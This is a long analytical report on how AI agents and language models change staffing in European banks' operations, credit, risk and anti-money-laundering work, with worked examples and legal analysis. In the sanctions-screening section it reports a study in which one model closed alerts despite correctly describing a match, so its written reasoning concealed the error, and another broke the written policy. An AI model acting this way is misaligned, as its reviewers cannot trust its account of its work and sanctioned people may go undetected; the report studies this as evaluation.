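Smartstream, which sells reconciliation software, describes agents that investigate these mismatches by retrieving data from the bank's other systems. Its example is a large bank where senior staff had been spending their time on routine investigations. *Smartstream Smart Agents Delivers 70% Reduction in Back-Office Investigation Time* (FF News, April 2026) reported the 70% figure and added that the software cut a process of several days to minutes. Going from days to minutes would be a reduction of well over 90%, so the two figures cannot measure the same thing.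 Smartstream does not name the bank, so this is weaker evidence than BNY's.

Banks will soon have less time for such investigations. On 11 October 2027, markets in the EU, the UK and Switzerland will start settling securities trades one business day after the trade instead of two. Toulon thinks the change could help hiring in operations at first, because many firms are not ready, and later favour AI agents, because they work fast.

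### Loan and mortgage files

Text recognition took over some of the typing clerks did for mortgage applications, mostly from standard forms. Language models can also handle documents that vary from one employer or country to the next. Marnix van Stiphout, ING's chief operations officer, said in FStech's *All of ING's product fulfilment is likely to be impacted* that the Dutch bank could develop a document-reading agent for its home market and then use it in Germany and elsewhere.

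ING has also piloted an agent in the Netherlands for applications that would normally need manual assessment. According to ING, the agent analyses the case, helps explain the possible outcomes and suggests next steps. FF News listed its tasks as extracting data, checking compliance with the bank's policy and preparing documents. An employee makes the final decision on every application.

ING's agent therefore works on the difficult files that earlier automation left to people. If it handles them reliably, the remaining manual work is less of a barrier to job cuts than it would seem from the record of older tools.

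The measured gain is moderate so far. ING told investors in March 2026 that agentic AI had raised productivity in Dutch mortgages by 10% to 15% and that it was introducing similar tools in Germany, according to Quartr's *ING Groep (INGA) Morgan Stanley European Financials Conference 2026 summary* (2026). That lets the bank process the same number of applications with 9% to 13% less labour. This reduction is well below what Morgan Stanley's 30% would imply, but ING was still planning the project in late 2025 and intends to give the agent more tasks. Van Stiphout told Computer Weekly in 2025 that he expected some operations work to need 25% fewer people, although ING could use their time for growth and more complex tasks.

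ABN AMRO says its AI assistant for corporate loans, "Lenny", fills in credit templates and drafts proposals from documents that the lender uploads. The bank publishes no figure for how much time Lenny saves. Any time it saves goes to corporate bankers, who are front-office staff.

The table shows the steps in handling the couple's €300,000 mortgage, from arrival to booking, at an imaginary bank that uses AI much as ING describes. "Automated" means nobody looks at the step unless the software flags a problem, and "assisted" means AI or a script prepares the work and a person checks it.

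| Step | Status | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Open the file and sort the documents | Automated | A script creates the file, and a model recognises which document is a payslip and which a bank statement |
| Read income, debts and savings | Automated | A language model extracts the figures a clerk used to type |
| Look for contradictions and missing papers | Assisted | An agent lists the problems and drafts a message to the broker, which a clerk checks and sends |
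| Check identity and the source of the deposit | Assisted | Software compares the documents, and staff handle anything unusual under compliance's rules |
| Test the file against lending policy | Assisted | A script calculates that the loan is 80% of the flat's price, and an agent explains any exception |
| Decide whether to lend | Human | An employee approves or rejects the application |
| Prepare the offer and contract | Automated | A script fills in a standard template |
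| Sign, and register the bank's claim on the flat | Human | The couple sign, and people outside the bank take part as well |
| Pay out the money | Assisted | A script prepares the payment, and an employee releases it |
| Book the loan and start monthly collection | Automated | Scripts update the ledger and create the direct debit |

The newer tools mainly affect the steps before the loan decision. Scripts could already produce a standard contract and book a loan, so language models save little work on those steps.

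How much time the bank saves depends on how the couple earn their income. If both have permanent jobs, an employee may need only a few minutes to confirm what the software found. If one of them runs a café whose profit halved last year and then recovered, the software can extract the profits from three sets of accounts and flag the dip. The employee still has to judge which year best represents the couple's future income, and may want to phone the broker first.

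### Customer calls

Traditionally, a menu ("press 2 for cards") is meant to send each call to the right team. A call-centre agent then talks to the customer, carries out the request and, after the call, writes a note for the next colleague who opens the file.

Newer tools use speech recognition to transcribe calls and a language model to summarise the transcripts. ABN AMRO reports that its summaries help advisers cut the time they spend after each call by "up to 50%". The average saving is probably smaller, since "up to" suggests a best case, and the bank does not disclose how long the notes took before.

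Barclays has used AI to summarise more than eight million customer calls at its American consumer bank, not in Europe, although that bank's staff may well be part of the group's headcount. The summaries record why the customer called, what the agent did and what should happen next. The next agent can see this history quickly, which should shorten complicated calls. Barclays mentioned "measurable efficiency gains" in February 2026 but published only the number of calls, and said it was still measuring the benefits. Human agents still make all decisions about customers' accounts.

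Two other banks give their savings in hours. In Spain, Santander's software analysed ten million calls in 2024 and filled in customer records automatically, which freed more than 100,000 working hours a year, Computer Weekly reported. That is 36 seconds per call, or just over 60 jobs if a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year. NatWest Group's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow's banking through technology* puts the saving from call summaries and simpler complaint responses in the British bank's retail business at more than 70,000 hours. On the same assumption, that equals about 44 jobs at a bank with about 60,000 staff.

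Banks save far more time when the customer never speaks to an agent. In the UK, Santander is introducing a voice system for questions about cards. The bank says it aims to resolve 240,000 calls a year without staff, 40% of the volume, and expects this to free 45,000 hours for its service teams. If it meets these targets, it will save about 11 minutes per call, nearly 20 times the saving from automatic record-keeping in Spain.

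ING already reports a 40% fall in the volume of work at its contact centres, and its chatbots resolve about 80% of queries without staff, according to Quartr. AI may not account for all of the fall, because Van Stiphout told FStech that ING had also spent 18 months removing the problems that make customers call. He said ING turns off chatbot conversations that leave too many customers dissatisfied and sends those customers to a person.

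Chatbots mostly handle simple requests. Commerzbank's assistant, Ava, can order or block a credit card and change its limit, but refers complex enquiries to the German bank's customer centre, according to FStech's *Commerzbank launches in-app AI assistant*. The calls left for staff are therefore longer on average. If 40% of calls take four minutes and the rest take ten, a chatbot that handles all the short ones reduces the number of calls staff take by 40%, but the time they spend on calls by only 21%.

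AI can also make and route calls. At Santander Portugal, software that recognises what callers want helps route more than 150,000 calls a month, and a voice agent called Alice took over all outbound calls, according to the Euromoney article that Santander sponsored. Better routing saves time when it prevents a transfer, because the customer doesn't have to explain the problem twice.

### Writing and testing software

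Some definitions of central services include software developers, whose work AI is changing faster than most. Traditionally, a developer writes the code and its tests and fixes what fails, then a colleague reviews the change before the bank releases it. Scripts have long run the tests automatically. The first AI assistants suggested the next few lines as the developer typed. Agents can take a written request, change several files, run the tests and correct their own errors. People still decide what to build, review the result and take responsibility if the payments system goes down.

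Santander says AI developed 40% of its code in June 2026, and that more than 17,000 people there were using agents in software development in May. At NatWest, 12,000 coders were using AI by the end of 2025, and it wrote about 35% of the code. Microsoft reported in 2026 that Lloyds had given an AI coding assistant to more than 10,000 engineers.

When AI writes 40% of a bank's code, the bank saves less than 40% of its developers' time, because developers still have to describe what they want and check the result. AI also makes code cheaper to write, so a bank may produce more of it, including small tools that nobody would have paid a developer to build.

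The productivity claims vary widely. Santander's developers had become up to 30% more productive by 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Santander expands AI-first strategy with OpenAI*. BBVA, another Spanish bank, saves 50% in software development, according to a headline in Diari València's *BBVA*. NatWest reported that productivity rose tenfold in trials of "agentic led engineering" at two of its units, but did not explain how it measured this. In early 2026 it was extending the method to the whole bank. In July 2026 its chief executive, Paul Thwaite, told investors that AI helps deliver new customer propositions "in hours rather than weeks", according to NatWest Group's *Q2 2026 Results Call Transcript*. Like BNY's open investigations, this measures waiting time, which can fall much further than labour.

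A tenfold gain is credible for writing code, because current agents can complete tasks that would take a developer a day or more. The effect on the number of developers depends on how much of their week they spend writing code. If a developer spends 30% of the week on it and an agent makes that part ten times faster, the developer saves 27% of the week. The saving grows if agents also take over testing and documentation.

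A bank can use such gains without employing fewer developers. NatWest hired almost 1,000 software engineers in 2025, the same year AI came to write a third of its code.

### Why a faster step saves less of the job

When AI speeds up one step of a job, it saves a smaller percentage of the employee's total time than of the time spent on that step, and the same applies to a department's hours. For example, a call-centre agent might spend six minutes talking to each customer and two minutes writing the note. If AI halves the note-writing time, as in ABN AMRO's best case, the total falls from eight minutes to seven, a saving of 12.5%.

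But call-centre agents also wait for calls, answer emails, attend training and take breaks. If calls and notes fill 70% of their paid time, the saving drops to just under 9% of the job. Even software that wrote every note instantly and perfectly would save only 17.5%, the full share of paid time spent on notes.

Whether a bank can turn a 9% saving in staff time into fewer posts depends on how it organises the work. Any agent in a call centre can take the next call, so a team of 100 could manage with about 91. A payments team might have four people, each of whom knows a different currency or system. If each saves 9% of the week, or about three and a half hours, the bank still needs all four.

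Estimates for whole jobs are lower than those for single steps. Lloyds staff who use Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, said in a survey that it saves them 46 minutes a day, or about 10% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, according to MoneyAge's *Lloyds scales AI tools across group*. BBVA's employees save three hours a week, or about 8% of a 40-hour week, according to OpenAI's *How BBVA is scaling AI from pilot to practice across the org* (2025). OpenAI supplies the software and has an interest in the result. People who report their own savings may also overestimate them by forgetting time spent correcting AI's drafts.

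PYMNTS's *Lloyds Banking Group Mobilizes 800 AI Models to Slash Costs* (2026) reported a lower figure, with Lloyds expecting AI to improve productivity by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year over the next decade, or 4% to 13% in total. The range resembles economists' forecasts for whole countries, so it may describe the British economy rather than the bank.

Santander says AI produced €35 million of "business value" in the first quarter of 2026, or about €190 for each of its 185,000 employees, and expects more than €200 million for the full year. These sums include extra revenue as well as lower costs, so the labour saving must be smaller. But most staff gained access to AI tools only in the middle of the year.

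General assistants like Copilot save many people a little time, while agents built for a particular process could remove more of the work. Some banks are still at an early stage with such agents. BBVA had been developing agents for more than a year when its head of AI transformation, Antonio Bravo, said in October 2026 that the bank was "already rolling out our first AI solutions" and would launch more in 2027, according to BBVA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

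ING's figures give a rough estimate of how much process agents could reduce the staff a bank needs. About a third of ING's workforce reports to van Stiphout, in operations, business support, payments, KYC and AML, data and AI, according to Quartr. If all of them matched the Dutch mortgage teams' gain of 10% to 15%, ING could do the same work with 3% to 4% fewer staff overall. If the 25% reduction that van Stiphout expected for certain tasks applied to all of them, the figure would be about 8%. Both estimates are below Morgan Stanley's low case of 10%, but they exclude ING's technology staff, and the 10% to 15% gain probably reflects only the first few months of the mortgage agent's use.

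## What AI does in the middle office and in risk management

Much of the work in the middle office and risk management is gathering evidence and explaining conclusions in writing, and AI can now do a good part of both.

### Controlling trades

The middle office of a trading business confirms trades, explains each day's profit or loss and watches the limits on traders' risk.

Electronic systems already confirm most standard trades. But a tailor-made derivative, a contract whose value depends on something like future interest rates, may run to 20 pages, and somebody has to compare the bank's version with the client's. A language model can compare the two and list the differences, such as payment dates that are a day apart.

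Controllers also have to explain why each desk made or lost money. Suppose a desk holds €10 million of bonds that lose about 5% of their value for each percentage point rise in interest rates. Rates rise by 0.1 percentage points, so the desk should have lost about €50,000, but its books show a loss of €80,000. A controller looks for the cause of the extra €30,000 loss and finds that a trader entered a €5 million purchase at a price of 100.6 instead of 100.

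Software has long calculated the expected €50,000. A person had to trace the other €30,000, because the cause could be a mistyped price, a late trade or a bad market quote. An AI agent can search the records, find the odd price and draft a note. The controller still has to settle the matter with the trader, who may dispute the explanation.

When a program reports that a trading desk has breached a risk limit, AI can help find out whether the breach is real or comes from faulty data, but a risk manager still has to make the desk sell.

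Banks publish little about AI in trade control, so any estimate of the labour it saves there is mostly guesswork. Some saving is likely, because trade control resembles the payment investigations that AI agents already handle at BNY.

### Old scoring models and new language models

Lenders have used statistical credit scoring for decades. A scoring model gives a weight to each fact about a borrower, such as income, debts and missed payments, and turns the total into a probability of default. The traditional method is logistic regression:

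probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

If a borrower's total is −3, the probability is 4.7%. If a missed payment adds 1 to the total, the probability rises to 11.9%.

Many banks now use machine learning to assess borrowers, mostly with models built from decision trees. These can learn, for example, that high debts matter more when income is irregular. They still turn a table of facts into a single number, whereas a language model can find a bad year in a café's accounts and describe it in a memo.

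The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) covered 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. None used generative AI for it, because of the development time, the cost and doubts about whether they could trust it. The workshops took place between May and August 2025, so some banks may have tried it since.

Credit scoring can remove the human decision. The banks in the workshops often automated small retail loans and left larger ones to people. By late 2025, three years into a project to speed up lending, ING was approving 65% of its unsecured consumer loans in the Netherlands within five minutes, S&P Global reported. ING's share of that market rose from 9% to more than 25%, so the bank used the faster process at least partly to lend more.

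Banks mainly value AI scoring for its accuracy. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) lists better risk assessment and lower default rates among the benefits, but adds that banks struggle to put a financial value on them.

Banks have already automated many small loans, so scoring is unlikely to cause many more job cuts. Language models are new and can do work that people still do, especially on loans to companies. They are therefore more likely than scoring to cause job losses in credit departments by 2030, even if people keep making the decisions.

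### Drafting the credit memo

A bank uses a credit memo to decide on a loan to a company. It describes the business and its industry, analyses the accounts, estimates whether future cash will cover the repayments and recommends terms. Analysts spend much of their time collecting the material for it.

TBC Bank, which is listed in London but operates in Georgia and Uzbekistan, has given the most specific figure. Its deputy chief executive, George Tkhelidze, told S&P Global that AI produces 60% to 70% of the "credit paper process" in corporate banking, including company analysis and financial assessment. He said this gave relationship managers more time for clients. As with AI-written code, AI probably saves a smaller share of staff time than that.

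Evidence from larger European banks is vaguer. ING uses generative AI in wholesale lending but has published no results. S&P Global's *A Bank Uses AI Backed by Trusted Data* (2026) describes an unnamed international bank based in Europe, where credit analysts had spent many hours on annual reports, ratings research and news. S&P's own software now gives them a first draft, and they still give final approval. S&P Global mentions "hours" saved but gives no measurement.

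nCino, which sells lending software, reports that AI can write most sections of the memo at one large bank. It also found that banks in Belgium rarely use AI in core lending decisions, although general office assistants are common there.

A good draft can be harder to review than it looks. S&P's software links its figures to their sources, so an analyst can quickly check whether the company's debt is really €40 million. But if the draft leaves out a lawsuit against the company, the links won't reveal it. The analyst has to know enough about the borrower to notice the omission.

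### Spotting borrowers in difficulty early

Banks want to know that a borrower is in trouble before it misses a payment, while they can still change the terms or ask for more security. Traditional early-warning systems track numbers such as account balances and overdraft use. Language models can also analyse news, annual reports and the borrower's emails.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 business borrowers, of which 200 will get into serious difficulty within a year. Its system catches 160 of them but also flags 5% of the 9,800 healthy ones, or 490. Staff then have 650 alerts to investigate, and three-quarters are false alarms. At two hours each, the alerts take 1,300 hours, a little less than one full-time job. If AI gathers the evidence and halves the time per alert, the bank saves 650 hours.

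Bankers spend between two days and a week on each regular review of a business client, according to nCino's customer interviews, as reported by FF News. nCino sells an AI agent for these reviews, so it has an interest in presenting them as slow.

The bank executives who took part in McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business* saw particular potential in early warning and memo drafting, but this doesn't show that banks have achieved results there. Banks may also use the time saved to monitor loans more closely. For example, the credit team in S&P's case study valued being able to refresh a memo with a click, which let it follow loans in a way it couldn't before.

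AI does more of the work once a customer has missed a payment. At TBC Bank, AI agents handle 90% of payment reminders to customers in early arrears.

### Checking the bank's own models

Many large banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they need to cover possible losses. Specialists who did not build a model have to validate it by testing its data, method and predictions.

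For example, a model might predict that 2% of 10,000 borrowers, or 200, will default, when 260 actually do. If defaults are independent of one another, chance typically moves the number by about 14 in either direction (√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98)). A difference of 60 is more than four times as large, so the model is probably too optimistic. But defaults cluster in a recession, so the validator has to judge whether the model is wrong or the year was unusual.

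AI agents can help validate a model by writing the test code, rebuilding the model from its documentation to see whether the documentation is missing anything, and drafting the report. Current agents write code well, so this should save validators a good deal of time. In 2025, though, few of the banks in the ECB's workshops had automated validation tools.

### What the law requires of people

#### The AI Act

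The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness, with an exception for AI used to detect financial fraud. The law firm William Fry reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines expressly include scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages. AI that assesses loans to companies is outside this category.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its provider substantially modifies it later. The amending regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards.

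Osborne Clarke (2026), another law firm, has published the amended Act with the changes marked. Under it, a bank must assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must be able to override the system and must know that people tend to rely too much on such tools. The bank must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, keep logs and tell applicants that it uses the system. The Act requires two people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, so a bank does not need a person to confirm each credit decision.

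Some tools will be exempt from these duties. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. A tool that only sorts the papers in a mortgage file might qualify, but one that recommends refusing the loan would not. According to DLA Piper (2026), models that calculate capital for loans to individuals are also typically exempt if the bank does not use them to assess applicants.

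It is less certain whether logistic regression, the oldest scoring method, counts as high-risk. The ECB has proposed that it generally should not, because it is transparent and well established, iason reported.

#### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits automated lending. Its Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. The law firm TLT lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or another law allows it. A bank that relies on contract or consent must let the customer ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

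The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the rule broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The CJEU (2023) ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in whether the customer gets credit. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

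A bank therefore can't safely avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve whatever the score suggests. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* likewise concluded that human involvement made no difference where people followed the score almost every time. The bank needs either a person who really decides, or both a valid exception and a person available on request.

The second option requires few staff. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 small-loan applications a year and an employee spends 20 minutes on each. That takes about 3,300 hours, or two full-time jobs. If software decides instead and refuses 3,000 people, and 5% of them ask for a one-hour review, staff spend 150 hours. Some banks in the ECB's workshops already limited the human role to explaining the decision to customers who asked.

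The rule may change because the Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft by the Council, which represents member states, seemed to drop the change. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed its position on the wider data-protection package in October 2026 and now has to negotiate the final text.

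#### Independent risk control

EU banking law, mainly the Capital Requirements Directive, requires banks to have a risk-management function that is independent of the business it checks and has enough authority and resources. Banks speak of three lines of defence: the business that takes the risk, the risk and compliance staff who control it, and the internal auditors who check both.

This rule protects a separate department with a senior person in charge. It does not set a number of staff or require a person for every loan, although supervisors can object if a department becomes too small to do its job. Unlike the AI Act's credit rules and Article 22, it also covers lending to companies.

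AI could weaken this independence even if the organisation chart stays the same. At some larger banks in the ECB's workshops, a central team in the first line supplies the AI models. If sales staff draft a loan proposal with one of these models and risk staff review it with the same model, both may miss the same problem. Singh and colleagues say the second and third lines may need to develop their oversight of AI further.

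| Rule | Person for each decision | Person in charge | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, loans to individuals | No | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR Article 22, loans to individuals | Only without a valid exception; otherwise on request | Not specified | Yes |
| Independent risk control, all loans | No | Yes | Yes |

The law prevents a bank from removing everybody, but it allows large cuts. Banks' own lending policies, which often require a person to approve larger loans, probably protect more jobs for now.

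### Does AI create new risk work?

Banks also have to test their AI models, checking whether a memo tool invents figures, whether a scoring model treats groups of applicants unfairly, and whether either gets worse over time. In a speech summarised by iason, the ECB warned that validating an AI system once is not enough and that banks have to monitor it continuously. Some banks have appointed chief AI officers or given staff the right to veto uses of AI, and about half of the banks in the workshops had set up dedicated policies or committees.

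There will probably be fewer new jobs than this list suggests. Nine of the 13 banks had fully integrated AI risks into their existing risk-management function, and only one had a dedicated unit for all AI risks. Some gave the role of AI officer to their chief data officer instead of creating a new post. Banks can also automate part of the monitoring.

Validation work grows mainly with the number of models. Validating a scoring model takes about as long for 10,000 applicants as for a million, so a large bank can spread the cost over more applicants. Language models need more attention, because each memo is different and somebody has to check a sample. A bank that buys its model from a supplier may also have to repeat its tests when the supplier changes the model.

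AI probably creates less risk-management work than it saves. The new jobs will also often go to different people, since an analyst who knows the construction industry can't necessarily test a language model.

### A credit team of ten

In an example with invented figures, ten analysts assess loans to companies, and each works 1,600 hours a year. Together they write 300 memos a year. Each memo takes 20 hours to research and draft, and another 12 to question the borrower, judge the risk and answer the credit committee. Memos therefore take up 9,600 of the team's 16,000 hours, and the rest goes into monitoring existing loans, training and meetings.

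AI now drafts every memo, replacing 20 of the 32 hours each memo took. That is 63%, close to the share TBC Bank reports. But analysts must check each draft. If that takes six hours, the team saves 14 hours per memo and 4,200 hours a year, equivalent to 2.6 posts.

The table first shows how the result changes with the time spent on checking. It then shows the result after deducting 800 hours a year for testing and monitoring the AI tool, and finally the result if the bank also wants 20% more memos because they have become cheaper.

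| Time to check each draft | Posts saved | After testing the AI tool | After 20% more memos as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 6 hours | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 12 hours | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The saving depends most on checking time. Two hours may be enough for a simple loan to a company the analyst has known for years. For a new borrower with subsidiaries in four countries, an analyst who spent only two hours checking would mostly be trusting the draft. The saving is larger if several teams share the AI tool, because each team's share of the testing is then less than 800 hours.

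The borrowers are companies, so neither the AI Act's credit rules nor Article 22 would stop the bank from reducing the team. The rule on independence would still require someone outside the sales department to control the risk.

With six hours of checking, the team saves 26% of its labour, slightly more than the 23% that Morgan Stanley's 30% productivity gain implies. Testing the tool reduces the saving to 21%, and the extra memos reduce it to about 15%.

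## What AI does in compliance: customer checks and money-laundering alerts

Like a credit team, a compliance department gathers evidence and writes up conclusions, but it spends much of its time on customers who have done nothing wrong, because most of the alerts it investigates are false positives. Software that could clear these alerts would save a great deal of work, but it might also clear some of the few that are genuine.

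### Why compliance departments grew

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), found that many banks broke the AML rules, and several of them reached large settlements with prosecutors in 2018 and 2021 (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2026). ING, which the public prosecutor considered negligent in preventing money laundering, agreed to pay €775 million in September 2018 (NL Times, 2018). ABN AMRO settled in 2021.

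DNB also set deadlines for banks to repair their controls, which often meant re-checking existing customers. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that ABN AMRO reserved €114 million in 2019 for checks on its retail customers and assigned 100 staff to the work. The bank's chief executive said it needed to estimate the risk attached to each client.

By 2024, the banks that the Netherlands Court of Audit examined had about 13,000 full-time equivalents (FTE) working against money laundering. The court put the cost to banks at €1.6 billion that year. Its summary gives no staff figure from before the settlements, but it shows that the number of unusual transactions Dutch banks reported rose from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024.

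Dutch banks still had about 13,000 anti-money-laundering (AML) staff in October 2025, roughly a fifth of their workforce, according to DutchNews.nl's *Banks expect to cut 2,600 money laundering check jobs* (2025). The banks expected to cut 2,600 of these jobs within two years as AI took over routine work. That is 20% of AML staff and, on these figures, about 4% of all Dutch bank staff. ABN AMRO wants to replace 35% of its AML staff with AI, according to DutchNews.nl's *ING to cut 1,250 jobs worldwide, many in anti-money laundering* (2026). Cuts of this size in a single function make a 10% reduction in a bank's workforce look much easier to reach.

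These cuts have other causes besides AI. Executives from four Dutch banks said the years of heavy hiring were over because they had cleared their backlogs. A bank that hired people to re-check old files doesn't need them all once the work is done. The Netherlands may also be an extreme case. Its banks have to report transactions at a lower threshold than banks elsewhere in Europe, and EU rules will remove that difference in 2027. Dutch banks could then have fewer reports to write even without AI.

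### Customer checks

KYC begins when a customer applies for an account. The bank verifies the person's identity or finds out who owns the company, asks what the account is for, and may ask where the money comes from. It then rates the customer's risk and repeats the review from time to time.

The new EU rules allow at most one year between reviews of higher-risk customers and five years for everyone else, according to the software company Vestlane. A bank with a million customers, 2% of them higher-risk, would therefore need at least 216,000 reviews a year (20,000 + 980,000 ÷ 5).

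Banks can use machine learning to choose which customers to review first. The Dutch Banking Association suggested using it to prioritise customers whose circumstances have changed, instead of reviewing everyone at regular intervals, AML Intelligence reported. The maximum intervals between reviews limit how far banks can do this.

ING uses data it already holds to avoid asking customers for information. A full check involves about 100 questions. In Computer Weekly's *ING Bank transforming operations through agentic AI*, van Stiphout said the bank's model could probably answer 70 or 80 of them from public sources and from how the customer banks, which he considered more than enough for a first conclusion. He said a check now takes seconds, while the old method took a day at best and weeks at worst.

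Those times include waiting for the customer to reply. ING's automation target is a better guide to labour. According to Quartr, ING told investors in March 2026 that it aims to automate 80% of "manual fallouts", the cases that software fails to complete and passes to staff. If ING reaches that target, the remaining fifth will probably be the slowest cases, such as a company with owners in several countries.

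Language models help mainly with documents and news. A company may send the bank hundreds of scanned pages, only a few of which name its owners. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026) describes a system that converts each page to text, ranks the pages by how likely they are to contain what the bank needs, and sends only the highest-ranked pages to a model that can read both text and layout. Staff can check the extracted facts, but this step is optional.

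Banks also search the news for signs that a customer has been involved in crime. A keyword search for a common name may return dozens of articles about other people. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) tests an agent that reads the top ten search results. The agent estimates whether each page is about the right person, how negative the page is, and how risky the person's activities are. It then gives the person an overall score from 0 to 1.

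With three language models, people under American sanctions scored 0.73 to 0.86 on average. Prolific computer scientists, whom the researchers assumed to be innocent, scored below 0.03, and politicians and other public office-holders scored below 0.09. This was a fairly easy test, because the web has many pages about sanctioned people and well-known scientists. People on financial regulators' watchlists averaged only about 0.17, although a bank would want to know that a regulator had fined or banned a customer. A café owner who shares a name with a fraudster would be a harder test of whether the agent can tell people apart.

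Some banks want AI agents to run the whole customer-check process. *Banks eye agentic AI to streamline KYC workflows* reports that JP Morgan was building a system intended to cut client onboarding from as much as five days to less than a minute.

### Transaction monitoring

Once a customer has an account, the bank monitors their payments. It traditionally uses rules such as "raise an alert if a customer pays more than ten new recipients in a week". A criminal who knows or guesses the limit can stay below it, and if the bank lowers the limit, it flags more innocent customers, such as students splitting their rent.

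Machine-learning models assess many signs together. According to the Dutch Banking Association's paper, they can either raise alerts themselves or score the alerts that the rules raise and automatically discard those below a threshold. Discarding alerts removes work immediately, because nobody reviews them.

In the best-known example, HSBC checks about 980 million transactions a month with a system it developed with Google. According to HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*, the system finds two to four times as much financial crime as before and produces 60% fewer false positives. Google Cloud instead gives the 60% as the fall in all alerts. It adds that HSBC found twice as much crime in commercial banking and almost four times as much in retail banking.

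Both companies gain from good results, and neither explains how it counted "financial crime". But HSBC has stood by the figures for some time. In October 2025 Nish Ranatunga, who heads its financial-crime risk models, said the bank was finding more than twice as many cases to report as under the old rules, and four times faster (O'Donogue, 2025, *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*).

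The system has been running at HSBC in the UK since the second half of 2021 and in Mexico and Singapore since late 2022, according to Celent's *HSBC*. So it doesn't depend on the recent advances in language models, and HSBC made much of this saving years before Morgan Stanley's forecast. It can't make the same saving again by 2030, although lenders that still rely on rules can.

A newer system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, combines machine learning with a language model to look for "money mules", customers whose accounts criminals use to pass on stolen money. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model scores each customer on 280 features, such as how quickly money leaves the account after it arrives. A second program works out which ten features contributed most to the score, and a language model turns them into a short explanation for the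 analyst. The bank instructs the language model to mention only those ten features, to stop it from inventing reasons.

Analysts at OCBC confirmed 61% of alerts as money mules under the old rules and 89% with the new system. False alerts fell from about 82 to about 33 a month, but total alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month, so analysts had more to review. They reported that the written explanations made the reviews less mentally tiring, though Zhang and colleagues give no figure for time saved.

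The number of alerts depends partly on how many analysts the bank has to review them. OCBC's model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but its analysts can investigate only about 100, so the bank sets the alert threshold to keep the queue manageable. Under that limit, a better model lets the same analysts catch more criminals. The bank could cut staff instead, but that would mean choosing to leave suspicious customers uninvestigated.

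### Sanctions screening

Banks may not deal with people on sanctions lists, so they use software that compares customers' names with the lists and raises an alert when it finds a similar name. An analyst checks whether the customer's name or date of birth rules out a match, and passes doubtful cases to a more senior investigator. The analyst's check is repetitive and follows written rules, so a language model should be good at it.

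Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, published the most careful public test, *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, in November 2026. Huyut created 12,200 fictional customers from the British and EU sanctions lists. Some were listed people with a misspelt name or a slightly wrong date of birth, and others were innocent people with similar names. Three language models that a bank could run on its own computers then followed a written policy to decide which alerts to close.

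The models saved senior investigators work by sending them between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000, compared with 24.4 under a simple rule that closed alerts only when the dates of birth conflicted. The models sent fewer because they could also distinguish between similar surnames.

The models also made mistakes that the simple rule did not. At first they seemed to meet the safety standard that Huyut had set in advance, but 21 of the test customers turned out to have faulty dates of birth. Without those customers, the rule missed none of the listed people who had triggered an alert, while the models missed 1.6% to 2.2% of them. One model often treated small date differences as conflicts, which the policy prohibited. Another usually described the match correctly but closed the alert anyway, so a reviewer who read only its reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

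Huyut suggests using ordinary software to compare the dates and the language model only for names, but did not test this combination. Larger models might also do better, since these three were of moderate size and ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

Screening missed the most listed people at the name-matching stage, before any model or analyst saw the case. Software that compares spellings found every listed person whose name matched exactly, but only 69% of those with a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Adding a model that compares names across languages raised this to 74%. Using AI here would create more work for analysts, because they would have to review each additional match.

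### Investigating alerts and reporting to the authorities

When a monitoring alert looks serious, an investigator collects the customer's transactions, KYC file and earlier alerts, and may ask the customer for an explanation. If the suspicion remains, the bank reports it to the national financial intelligence unit, which passes useful cases to the police.

ABN AMRO says its voice tool, GAIVA, summarises client conversations for anti-money-laundering analysts, but the bank doesn't publish how much time this saves. ING has software that helps close standard alerts. Van Stiphout told Computer Weekly that this raises productivity and allows the bank to "investigate more", so ING has used at least part of the gain for additional investigations.

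AI agents can also assemble the case file. In October 2025 Jaap van der Molen, ABN AMRO's head of financial crime, described AI that scans transactions and company records, after which analysts verify the results. "On paper you could build an entire case file with AI," he said.

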